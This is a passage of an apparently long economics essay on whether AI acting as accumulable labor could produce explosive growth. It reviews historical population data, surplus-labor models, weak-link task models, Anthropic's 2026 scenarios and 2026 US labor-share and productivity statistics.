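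Such differences can affect whether population growth appears to accelerate before 1500. With Kremer's estimate of 170 million people in the year 1, population grew by 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.061% a year over the next fifteen hundred. With 255 million, which is close to one of the other estimates, growth instead slows from 0.042% a year to 0.034% over the same periods.

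Kremer replies that random errors would make the relationship harder to find, and that he also finds it in three other sets of estimates. The larger danger is that the people who made the estimates filled gaps with their own theories. Kremer argues that his main source assumed bursts of growth followed by stagnation, which would count against his model. Later series of world output give little independent support. The one in Hanson (2000), for example, relies on the same early population estimates.

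Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's work, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy. But he argues that discarding them also removes some of the main evidence against smooth acceleration, because growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth curve implies. The remaining figures cover the period after 1500, when growth clearly sped up. Garfinkel answers that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised Old World populations in this period, which could happen only once.

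They also disagree about how strongly growth depends on size. When Garfinkel fits an equation to population before 1700, the exponent on population lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean steady exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model has an exponent of 1. David Roodman, in a reply to Garfinkel, points out that any exponent above zero makes growth accelerate, and he estimates 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. But his estimate includes the Industrial Revolution, so it cannot show that growth was accelerating before then. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it implied about a one in ten chance of world output as high as it was in 1820.

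### A smooth curve or separate jumps

Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that growth rose in separate jumps, one with farming and one with industry. Farmers could accumulate herds and cleared fields, but foragers on the move could not. Industrial economies burn fossil fuels and organize scientific research, while earlier ones got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Christiano objects that a long list of differences makes a jump less likely unless something explains why they all changed at once. Garfinkel replies that historians commonly believe these things changed within a few centuries, and that some of the changes caused others.

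If jumps explain the record better, the history of population is weaker evidence about AI. Higher output could have produced more people for thousands of years without making growth accelerate, and new sources of energy and new methods of research could have caused the jumps. Making labor accumulable again would then not be enough to restart the acceleration, though another jump would still be possible. Roodman notes that Hanson, who describes history as a series of jumps, expected another very large one within a century.

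Other accounts give the main role to institutions, such as laws that let people keep what they earn from an invention. These accounts try to explain why industry grew first in Europe, even though China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million by Kremer's own figures. Kremer answers that his model applies to the whole world, or to regions with no contact with each other, because ideas travel. Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented, and institutions help to explain why some countries do this better than others.

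That answer explains differences between countries better than it explains why growth sped up when it did. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, combines both causes in one model. More people produce more ideas, which allow the population to grow. This population growth was necessary, but in his simulation the most important change in the transition to modern growth was that inventors received a larger share of output.

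The acceleration also took millennia, so it might seem a poor guide to the next few decades. Technology hardly changed for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed, according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900.

However, an economy that grows by 0.03% a year takes 2,300 years to double. On Kremer's figures, world population doubled only about eight times between 10,000 BC and 1800, while its growth rate rose more than a hundredfold, so the acceleration was fast when measured in doublings. People also take many years to grow up, whereas a chip factory can supply new AI workers far sooner. The long delays are therefore weak evidence that accumulable labor acts slowly. But slow growth also means that the record contains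 very few doublings, most of them in the centuries with the worst data.

### Workers from the countryside

In a poor country, the labor available to factories can grow with investment even if the population does not. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, divided such a country into a modern sector, run for profit, and a traditional one of peasants, craftsmen and servants. So many people share the traditional work that some could leave with little loss of output. Modern employers need to pay only a little above subsistence to attract them, however productive the new jobs are (summarized in United Nations 2008).

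This removes diminishing returns to capital for a time. Factory owners can hire workers for each new machine at the same wage, so it earns as much as the last one. Suppose owners earn 20% a year on their capital and reinvest half of it. Factories, jobs and factory output then grow by 10% a year without any new technology. Profits become a growing share of national income, which provides more savings to invest.

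Total growth speeds up as factories become a larger part of the economy. If factories start with 10% of output and grow 10% a year while everything else stays constant, total growth is 1% in the first year, 4.3% after twenty years and 6.6% after thirty. It can never exceed the factories' 10%, even though it would look as if it were rising without limit.

In Lewis's model, employers draw on workers who already exist, so the supply eventually runs out. Once few surplus workers remain, employers have to raise wages to attract more, and the usual diminishing returns come back. Ranis and Fei (1961) added that farming must become more productive in the meantime. Otherwise the remaining farmers can't grow enough food for the workers who left for factories, and the expansion stops early.

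### What drove growth in East Asia

From 1960 to 1990, output per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by more than 6% a year. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia.

In *The tyranny of numbers*, Young (1995) worked out how much of this growth came from using more inputs. A larger share of people had jobs, workers had more schooling, and investment rose steeply everywhere except in Hong Kong. Workers also left farming. In the working-paper version, Young reports that jobs outside farming grew one and a half to two times as fast as the working population, again except in Hong Kong. Output per person grew by 6% to 7% a year, but output per worker outside farming, adjusted for schooling, grew by only 3% to 4%. After Young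 also allowed for the extra capital, productivity growth was no faster than in many European and Latin American countries.

To see how much the move off the land could contribute, suppose the working population grows by 3% a year and jobs outside farming by 5%. If labor earns 65% of income, the extra two points of job growth add 1.3 points a year to output growth outside farming. If investment also gives the newcomers as much equipment as other workers have, they add the full two points. This is a large contribution, but most of the growth in these countries must have come from other sources.

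Imported technology was one of them, and Young's method cannot measure all of its effect. A machine bought from abroad counts as capital, even though it contains foreign know-how. Foreign methods also made each new machine earn more, so owners invested more than they otherwise would have. The productivity figures therefore understate what these countries gained from copying.

Young's earlier study of Hong Kong and Singapore found that the importance of productivity also varied a great deal. It contributed substantially to Hong Kong's growth and almost nothing to Singapore's, where capital and labor grew much faster. Singapore grew very quickly for decades mainly by adding machines and workers together. This supports the part of the growth models in which capital and labor expand in step, although Singapore did this partly by raising the share of people in work, which cannot rise forever.

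### China's long boom

According to figures Davidson cites, China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, which multiplied output more than thirtyfold. Hundreds of millions of people left farm work, while firms bought and adapted methods developed in richer countries. China also had a great deal of surplus rural labor before 1979 but grew more slowly then, so surplus labor was not enough to start the boom. Market reforms, investment and foreign technology gave people more productive work, and the large supply of workers helped the boom last.

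China's growth still fell well short of 30% a year, and it did not keep accelerating. This is only weak evidence against explosive growth from AI, because Chinese employers could not build workers. They had to recruit people from villages, then house and train them. AI workers would not come from a limited pool. But the world economy could not grow by copying technology from more advanced economies, as China did.

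China broadly followed Lewis's prediction as its surplus labor shrank. Factory wages rose quickly from the 2000s, and yearly economic growth fell from about 10% to about 6% by 2019 and 5% by 2024. Growth may also have slowed because the working-age population began to shrink in the 2010s, firms had fewer foreign methods left to copy, and years of heavy investment had lowered the return on new buildings and equipment. The end of cheap rural labor probably contributed to the slowdown, but the timing alone cannot show how much.

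## What if machines can do most human work but not all of it?

As long as some essential tasks need people, the number of people limits output, however good machines become at everything else. That limit could be far above what the world produces today, and an economy could grow very fast on the way to it. If machines took over 90% of all work, output might rise by less than threefold, or by a hundredfold. The size of the increase depends on how well other work can make up for the tasks that people keep, and on whether displaced workers move into those tasks.

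### The gain from making some work free

Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Write X for the output of those tasks and Z for the output of all the others. Total output Y then follows

Y^(−r) = a × X^(−r) + b × Z^(−r),

where a and b reflect how important the two groups are, and r is (1−σ)/σ, with σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, r is positive. In a competitive economy, each term divided by Y^(−r) is the share of income that its group earns. Call the first group's share s, so the second group earns 1−s.

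When X becomes infinite, X^(−r) falls to zero and the first term disappears. The remaining term is 1−s times the old value of Y^(−r), so output rises by a factor of

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American national income. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to everything a remote worker could do at a computer, which they take to be half of all labor income, or a third of all income. Output would rise by about 19%, which they round down to 18%.

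This calculation leaves the remaining work exactly as it was, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, Z rises as well. They used to earn a share s of income, so adding them to the other tasks multiplies Z by 1/(1−s), and total output rises in proportion. The combined gain is

[1/(1−s)]^(1/(1−σ)).

Automating a third of income now raises output by 78% instead of 19%. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level under both assumptions.

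| Share of income that machines take over | σ = 0.3, displaced inputs idle | σ = 0.3, displaced inputs move | σ = 0.5, displaced inputs idle | σ = 0.5, displaced inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The two assumptions suit different periods. In the first year or two after a sudden wave of automation, most displaced workers would still be retraining or looking for work, so the lower figures are closer to the truth. Over ten or twenty years, people change occupations and new workers train for different ones, so the higher figures fit better. Such moves are slow even in normal times. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, find that unemployed American managers and professionals who find work take a job outside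 office and professional occupations only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for sales and office workers.

The 78% figure assumes that equipment moves along with the workers, but the third of income in Jones and Tonetti's example consists entirely of wages. If only the workers move and the stock of machines stays the same, output rises by only about 48%, because the work that machines already did becomes scarce. The return on machines then rises, and investors add more until it falls back to its old level. By then, output is about 2.7 times what it was at the start. The gain from automation can therefore look modest after two years and very large after twenty.

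Spread over ten years, the gains from free computer work would be a little under 2% a year if the displaced workers stayed idle and about 6% a year if people and equipment moved. If machines took over 90% of all work and σ were 0.3, the gains would be 10% and 39% a year, respectively.

Erdil and Besiroglu base one of their three arguments for explosive growth on a surge of this kind, in which a lot of automation happens in a short time. They add that the surge might be temporary. At a σ of 0.3, growth would exceed 30% a year for a decade only if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks about as fast as machines took over the old ones.

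### What the estimates of σ measure

Output in these formulas is very sensitive to σ. If tasks that earn a third of income are automated and the displaced inputs sit idle, output rises by 14% when σ is 0.25, by 50% when it is 0.5 and by 238% when it is 0.75. When σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and infinite productivity in any group of tasks makes output infinite.

Economists have mostly estimated a different number, the elasticity between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti report that many studies have estimated it and almost always found it to be below 1. They cite a 2022 review of many studies, in which Gechert and co-authors argue for an average of 0.3, and a 2021 paper in which Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. Young recently estimated 0.4 to 0.5.

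The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, σ, because it also includes the effect of firms shifting tasks to machines when wages rise. An estimate of 0.5 between capital and labor therefore implies that σ is at most 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti use this to justify their value of 0.3. But published estimates put the upper limit anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so choosing 0.3 is a judgment. At 0.7, automating tasks that earn a third of income would multiply output by 2.6, even if the displaced workers stayed idle.

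Few studies directly estimate the elasticity of substitution between kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that goes back to a 2019 estimate by Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They note that some other estimates are below 1 and others above. Each occupation combines many tasks, and a hospital may find it easier to use more nurses and fewer doctors than to use more bandaging and less diagnosis. Estimates for occupations may therefore overstate how well one task can replace another.

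It is less clear whether estimates from past machines apply to AI. In a task model, σ describes how output depends on different kinds of work, whoever does them. A meal needs both cooking and ingredients whether a person or a robot cooks it. On this view, estimates of σ carry over to AI, but estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor do not. That elasticity also depends on how easily firms could give tasks to the machines of the time, and AI may make this far easier.

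A bigger problem is that the estimates come from fairly small changes in wages and machine prices, while the formulas apply them to work whose price falls to zero. The value of σ may not stay constant over that range. It might be higher, because firms that face one very expensive human step have a strong reason to redesign their product to avoid it. Banks, for instance, reduced their need for tellers partly by letting customers use cash machines and then phones, which made many visits to the counter unnecessary. The value might also be lower, if nothing can substitute for the last tasks left to people. The historical estimates are therefore good evidence that weak links exist, but much weaker evidence of how much they would limit output in an economy that had automated almost everything else.

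### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how partial automation might unfold. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. Research yields ideas, which improve machines quickly but people by only 0.5% a year. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks in both research and ordinary production. This raises output, which funds more research. The model assumes that new ideas get harder to find, that σ is 0.3, and that the economy invests 20% of its output in machines.

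The simulations differ in how fast machines improve. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer and electronics industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Jones and Tonetti run each version under three assumptions: people always keep 3% of the tasks, machines can do every task by some date, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

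If past patterns in private business continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. The three endings look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3% of the tasks, it slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. So if AI resembles earlier automation, we could not tell from growth over the next few decades which ending is coming.

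In a simulation where every industry improves the way computers did, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth peaks and then collapses. Even then, growth accelerates slowly by the standards of hyperbolic growth, because the tasks people still do limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

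Both simulations have features that affect how far their results can be relied on. The computer version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate in the other version, so it describes an economy that had already changed before the simulation began. The private-business version includes a drag of 0.6 percentage points a year from productivity outside the tasks themselves, which Jones and Tonetti needed to match the historical data. They let this drag fade away over time, which adds to growth whatever AI does and could account for a good part of the modest rise to 2.5%.

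Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback in a number they call Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even without more people. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ × n / (1−Φ), where n is the rate of population growth. They show that Φ is approximately

(improvement of people + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of output.

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98. Their more exact formula gives 0.95, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very distant future if population grows by 1% a year. For the computer industry Φ is about 2.

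The private-business figure is so close to 1 that small changes in the inputs can move it above or below 1. With σ at 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the approximation gives 1.3, and growth would eventually explode. With half the automation rate, it gives 0.57, and long-run growth would be 1.3% a year. The same two inputs made the historical estimates uncertain. The model supports the claim that weak links delay acceleration much better than it supports any particular date or rate.

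### Replies to the weak-link argument

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked when they wrote their review, has come to think explosive growth is more likely. Its *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with GATE, a model that links AI development to the rest of the economy. One version included investors' uncertainty and obstacles to workers changing jobs. The group concluded that explosive growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected. It concedes that no single model can include every bottleneck, but warns that modelers who keep adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may be forcing the result they want.

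That warning applies only partly to Jones and Tonetti. They took the speed of past automation from data, however rough, and their model allows growth to explode. But their figure of 3% for the tasks that people never lose is illustrative, and nothing in their data supports it over zero. The warning also applies to models without bottlenecks, since leaving bottlenecks out can force a result too.

A more basic reply is that AI may not take over tasks smoothly, each at the point where a machine and a person cost the same. A new AI system may do a task for half what a person costs on the day it appears, perhaps because one model can do thousands of tasks that no earlier software could. Each switch then brings an immediate gain. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that such jumps would add to growth, but their estimates leave them out.

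Automation could also be faster than in either simulation. In their data, the computer industry automated about 4% of its remaining human tasks each year, and they describe their two cases as extremes. A scenario in one of Jones's later projects goes well beyond both.

### Three scenarios from Anthropic

Korinek and colleagues wrote their September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. Charles Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, is one of its five authors. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that he and Anton Korinek have joined Anthropic and are on leave from their universities. Anthropic sells AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in what people expect AI to do. The paper says its views are not necessarily the company's, and it assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

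The model covers the United States until 2030 and, like Jones and Tonetti's, treats the economy as a set of tasks with σ below 1, in this case 0.5. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. The scenarios assume different values for how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much it raises productivity when they do, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks for people appear. The table shows these assumed values for 2030 and the model's results.

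| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, as a multiple | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.2 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
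| **Results** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A simple approximation shows where the gains come from. AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) by roughly

labor share × share of human work done with AI × gain on that work.

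With the gain measured in logarithms, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%, in the substantial scenario. Output rises much more because investors supply the computers and other capital that AI needs. In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13% higher than without AI and the capital stock is 56% larger.

The extreme scenario produces a larger gain than Jones and Tonetti's 18%, even though its AI is only 2.2 times as productive as people and theirs is infinitely productive. The scenario also automates less, since 30% of human work accounts for only about 18% of all income. Its gain is larger mainly because displaced workers can find other jobs and capital can grow, while the 18% figure assumes that neither happens. The higher σ also helps a little.

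In the extreme scenario, AI goes from doing about 1.4% of human work in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030. Machines take over roughly 8.6% of the remaining human work each year, about five times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business since 1950 and twice the rate for computers. That pace could not last long, because AI in the model can never affect more than the 62% of work that is cognitive, so its share could only double once more after 2030. The 15% growth rate measures how fast the economy moves to a higher level of output, and the paper doesn't claim it would persist.

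The scenario also requires a great deal of investment. Capital in the model's economy is worth about three and a half years of output, so a stock 56% larger means extra capital worth about two years of output. Investors would have to supply it in about three and a half years, which would take more than half of national output each year on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues say they chose a fairly responsive supply of capital because AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance on world markets. When they make this supply a third as responsive, output in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower instead of 10% higher. Even then, the capital stock has to be a third larger. The investment needed is the strongest reason to doubt that an economy could reach 15% growth by 2030,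 even if AI became capable enough.

In the extreme scenario, builders, care workers and others outside cognitive occupations earn 34% more than they would without AI, because their work is scarce and everyone still needs it. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, and 18% of those workers are unemployed. Total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra output.

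The model leaves out several things that would raise growth. It has no advances in robotics, and machines that were already doing tasks before 2024 do not improve. AI also contributes little to research, because it speeds up the discovery of ideas only by making the research budget larger. By 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario. The model also leaves out financial crises and the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs, which would lower growth.

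Public descriptions of the scenarios have been less precise than the paper. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says AI systems that improve themselves would probably drive the extreme scenario. The model's equations do not calculate self-improvement, which is at most a reason to assume high capabilities in 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, cited the scenario's $44 trillion figure for American output at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, and described AI as doing almost all knowledge-based tasks. In the paper, AI does about half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The article notes that the $44 trillion figure is not a prediction.

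Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to do. When they ran the answers through the model, the middle result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6% higher than without AI. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### The case for 4% to 5%

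The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are growing explosively but doubt that output will follow soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Imas recently joined Google, according to Jewish World Review.

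Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, so even their baseline means people become about twice as rich by the early 2040s. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas think most people would arrive at a much lower growth rate by picking a plausible level of future income than by guessing the rate directly. The exercise is useful for showing what a forecast implies, but a hundredfold increase may be possible even though it sounds wild.

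Standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, and Moll and Imas say that an ordinary textbook model can produce it with innocent-looking parameter values. They object that several things would have to happen together. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to destroy little value, and AI would have to speed up technological progress explosively by automating research.

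The condition about spending is the weak-link argument in another form. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, AI cuts the cost of a task by about 55%. With σ at 0.5, spending on that task falls by about a third, so work that used to take 18% of all spending takes about 12%. Growth stays high only because AI reaches new tasks each year faster than the old ones shrink as a share of spending. Moll and Imas expect spending to flow toward things that AI cannot fully produce, such as messy jobs that are hard to automate completely, "relational" goods whose value depends on who provides them, and scarce physical inputs.

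Korinek and colleagues leave buyers and cyberattacks out of their model, so the Anthropic scenarios cannot test those two conditions. They do bear on the condition about research. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% while the stock of ideas grows by only 2.0% a year, compared with 1.7% without AI. If that model is right, an economy could have a year or two of double-digit growth without an explosion in technology, by automating a large amount of existing work very quickly. It would need explosive research only to keep growth that high.

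The two papers are closer than their headlines suggest. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows by a little over 4% a year on average from mid-2026 to 2030, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Moll and Imas point out that only Anthropic's extreme scenario has double-digit growth. The papers still disagree about how soon firms will hand over a large part of office work to machines, and whether investors will pay for those machines in time. Moll and Imas have bet money that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, and they would come close to losing only in the extreme scenario.

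### Services that people want from other people

Some work may stay with people permanently because customers prefer it that way, even if AI can do every task equally well. Jones and Tonetti list examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sports. Better robots might eventually do the wiring, but a football match between robots would not replace one between people if spectators are paying for the skill and effort of human players.

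The work machines can't do eventually slows growth only if people find it hard to replace with what machines make. Suppose human-made services start at 10% of spending and their volume stays fixed, while machines produce everything else and increase that output by 40% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5, total output grows by 35% in the first year, but growth falls below 30% in the fourth year and below 10% in the tenth. Human-made services take up a growing share of spending, and total output never exceeds ten times its starting level. If σ is 1, the share of spending on human-made services stays at 10% and total output keeps growing by 35% a year.

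The volume of human services would probably grow, because people who lost other jobs could start providing them. If all of them did, ten times as many people would work in these services, and the ceiling on output would rise from ten times its starting level to a hundred times. If they moved at an even pace over ten years, output would grow by more than 30% a year throughout and reach about 24 times its starting level. Explosive growth could therefore last a decade even with this much work left to humans, if workers moved into it quickly, but growth would still slow down afterwards.

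Demand for many personal services could stop growing long before everybody worked in them, because they take up the customer's time as well as the worker's. Lessons, care and live performances can use more workers per customer, for example through smaller classes, but at some point an extra worker adds little.

Erdil and Besiroglu include the preference for human-made goods among nine arguments against explosive growth but do not find it decisive. They suspect that people who expect a strong dislike of AI-made goods and services may not be taking seriously what it would mean for AI to replace human labor flexibly across a wide range of tasks. Cloth fits their view, since customers bought enormous amounts of machine-made cloth and handwoven cloth survived mostly as a luxury. But buyers of cloth never met the weaver, and the preference for people is likely to be stronger where the relationship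 is part of the service, as in teaching, caring and entertainment. We will learn how strong it is only when machines can provide those services well and cheaply, so past spending on human services is weak evidence of whether they would hold back growth.

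## Do current data show AI acting as added labor?

Current data do not yet show AI acting as added labor in the American economy as a whole. By late 2026, labor's share of business income was near a record low and technology companies were investing far more than a year earlier, as one would expect if machines were starting to do people's work. But productivity was growing at about its average rate since 1947, and in software development, most of the increase in code did not result in more finished products.

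### What added labor would look like in the statistics

Suppose a company with 100 programmers doubles its spending on AI. If AI is a tool, the programmers work faster, but a second doubling helps less than the first because the same 100 people still have to decide what to build, check it and deal with customers. If AI acts as added labor, the company can finish twice as many projects with the same staff, and another doubling of AI and equipment doubles the number again.

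If AI were acting as added labor across an economy, capital's share of income would rise, productivity growth would accelerate, and investment would grow faster than output while owners built up their stock of AI. Output would also rise with computing power even if people worked no more hours.

Most of these signs can have other causes. Firms that raise prices faster than wages increase capital's share without buying any machines. Investors sometimes spend heavily on things that never pay off, and a good tool can speed up productivity growth for a decade. It would be much harder to find another explanation if output kept rising in step with computing power while hours stayed flat. The national accounts don't measure this directly, and the best evidence comes from particular kinds of work, such as programming.

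### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs like these in American data. He defines a singularity as a point after which progress in computing makes economic growth rise rapidly, and he sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year. Whether an economy reaches that point depends on how well information can replace everything else, since people still need physical goods such as food.

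In his simulation, the number of workers stays constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, but wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80 because workers receive a tiny share of an enormous output. Average pay is therefore a poor warning sign. Similarly, in Edhan and Hellman's model, total labor income can shrink because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

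Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were moving their spending toward goods that were getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, those with the fastest price declines took a slightly smaller share of spending. This slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year. Six information-technology categories, taken as a group, were an exception, with falling prices and a rising share of spending.

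He then applied six tests to production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses three of them and updates the results monthly. The table shows his findings beside the lab's results from July 1, 2026.

| Test | Result in 2017 | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
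| Rising capital share | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped: could point either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Dropped: no regular data |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation, around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The final version of his paper came out in 2021.

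Straight-line projections are a weak way to date such an event, because growth in his own simulation looks ordinary for decades before it takes off. The tests are better at showing what has already happened.

Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford group agrees that this could happen early on, but it dropped the capital-output test because it expects each unit of capital to produce more and more once machines can do most work, so the ratio would eventually fall. This matters for interpreting today's investment boom. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example with cheap AI workers, the ratio falls from 3.5 years of output to about eight months. Nordhaus also expected interest rates to fall toward zero, while the Stanford group expects them to rise.

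### Twelve indicators in 2026

The lab added other series, including output growth, interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve indicators. In July 2026 it rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

A strong rating can't show that AI caused a series to rise. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019 and then simulates where the series would be if it had stayed at its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% counts as mild. A series that was already climbing before modern AI existed can therefore earn a strong rating by continuing to climb, as the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets did. The lab designed the rating this way because it also treats the persistence of an old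 trend as evidence.

The most direct test of whether labor is becoming accumulable is the lab's network-adjusted capital share. This is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting the firm's suppliers and their suppliers in turn. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. In electronics, the industry that makes AI hardware, the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak earlier this century.

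### Why labor's share fell

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a labor share for nonfarm businesses, which make up about three quarters of the American economy. It is lower than the economy-wide figures that growth models use, so only the changes are comparable. The share was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) and 54.1% in the first estimate for early 2026 (reported by Indeed Hiring Lab). The bureau put the second quarter at 52.9% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026), then revised it to 52.8% (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share was 53.0% in the third quarter (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

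Reports on each of these quarters called labor's share the lowest since the series began in 1947, even though 54.1% is higher than 53.8% and 53.0% is higher than 52.8%. Labor's share is very low by historical standards, but the bureau's revisions can be about as large as the changes between quarters, so the figures for individual quarters are weak evidence of its direction.

The second quarter also shows how the share can fall without much help from machines. The labor share equals

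hourly pay / (price of output × output per hour),

so it falls when prices or productivity rise faster than pay. In that quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, prices at 7.0% and output per hour at only 1.4%. About three quarters of the fall in the labor share came from prices outrunning pay, and a quarter from productivity. If firms had been replacing large numbers of workers with AI, output per hour should have jumped.

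The longer decline is harder to explain this way, because it has continued through periods of low inflation. But it began decades before firms could use today's AI, and Nordhaus noted that some economists attributed much of the earlier rise in capital's share to housing or measurement problems. Automation may have contributed, as it did in some earlier periods, but the aggregate figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of older machines or higher profits.

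### Productivity since 2020

Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's report gives an annualized rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, which looks like growth without added workers.

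Data from a single quarter are unreliable, though. In the wider business sector, which includes farms, annualized quarterly productivity growth ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% during 2025. In 2024, output in that sector rose by 3.0% while hours did not rise, so a few quarters of flat hours are not new.

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. But the faster pace only returns productivity growth to roughly its average since 1947, 2.1%. The period also includes almost three years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

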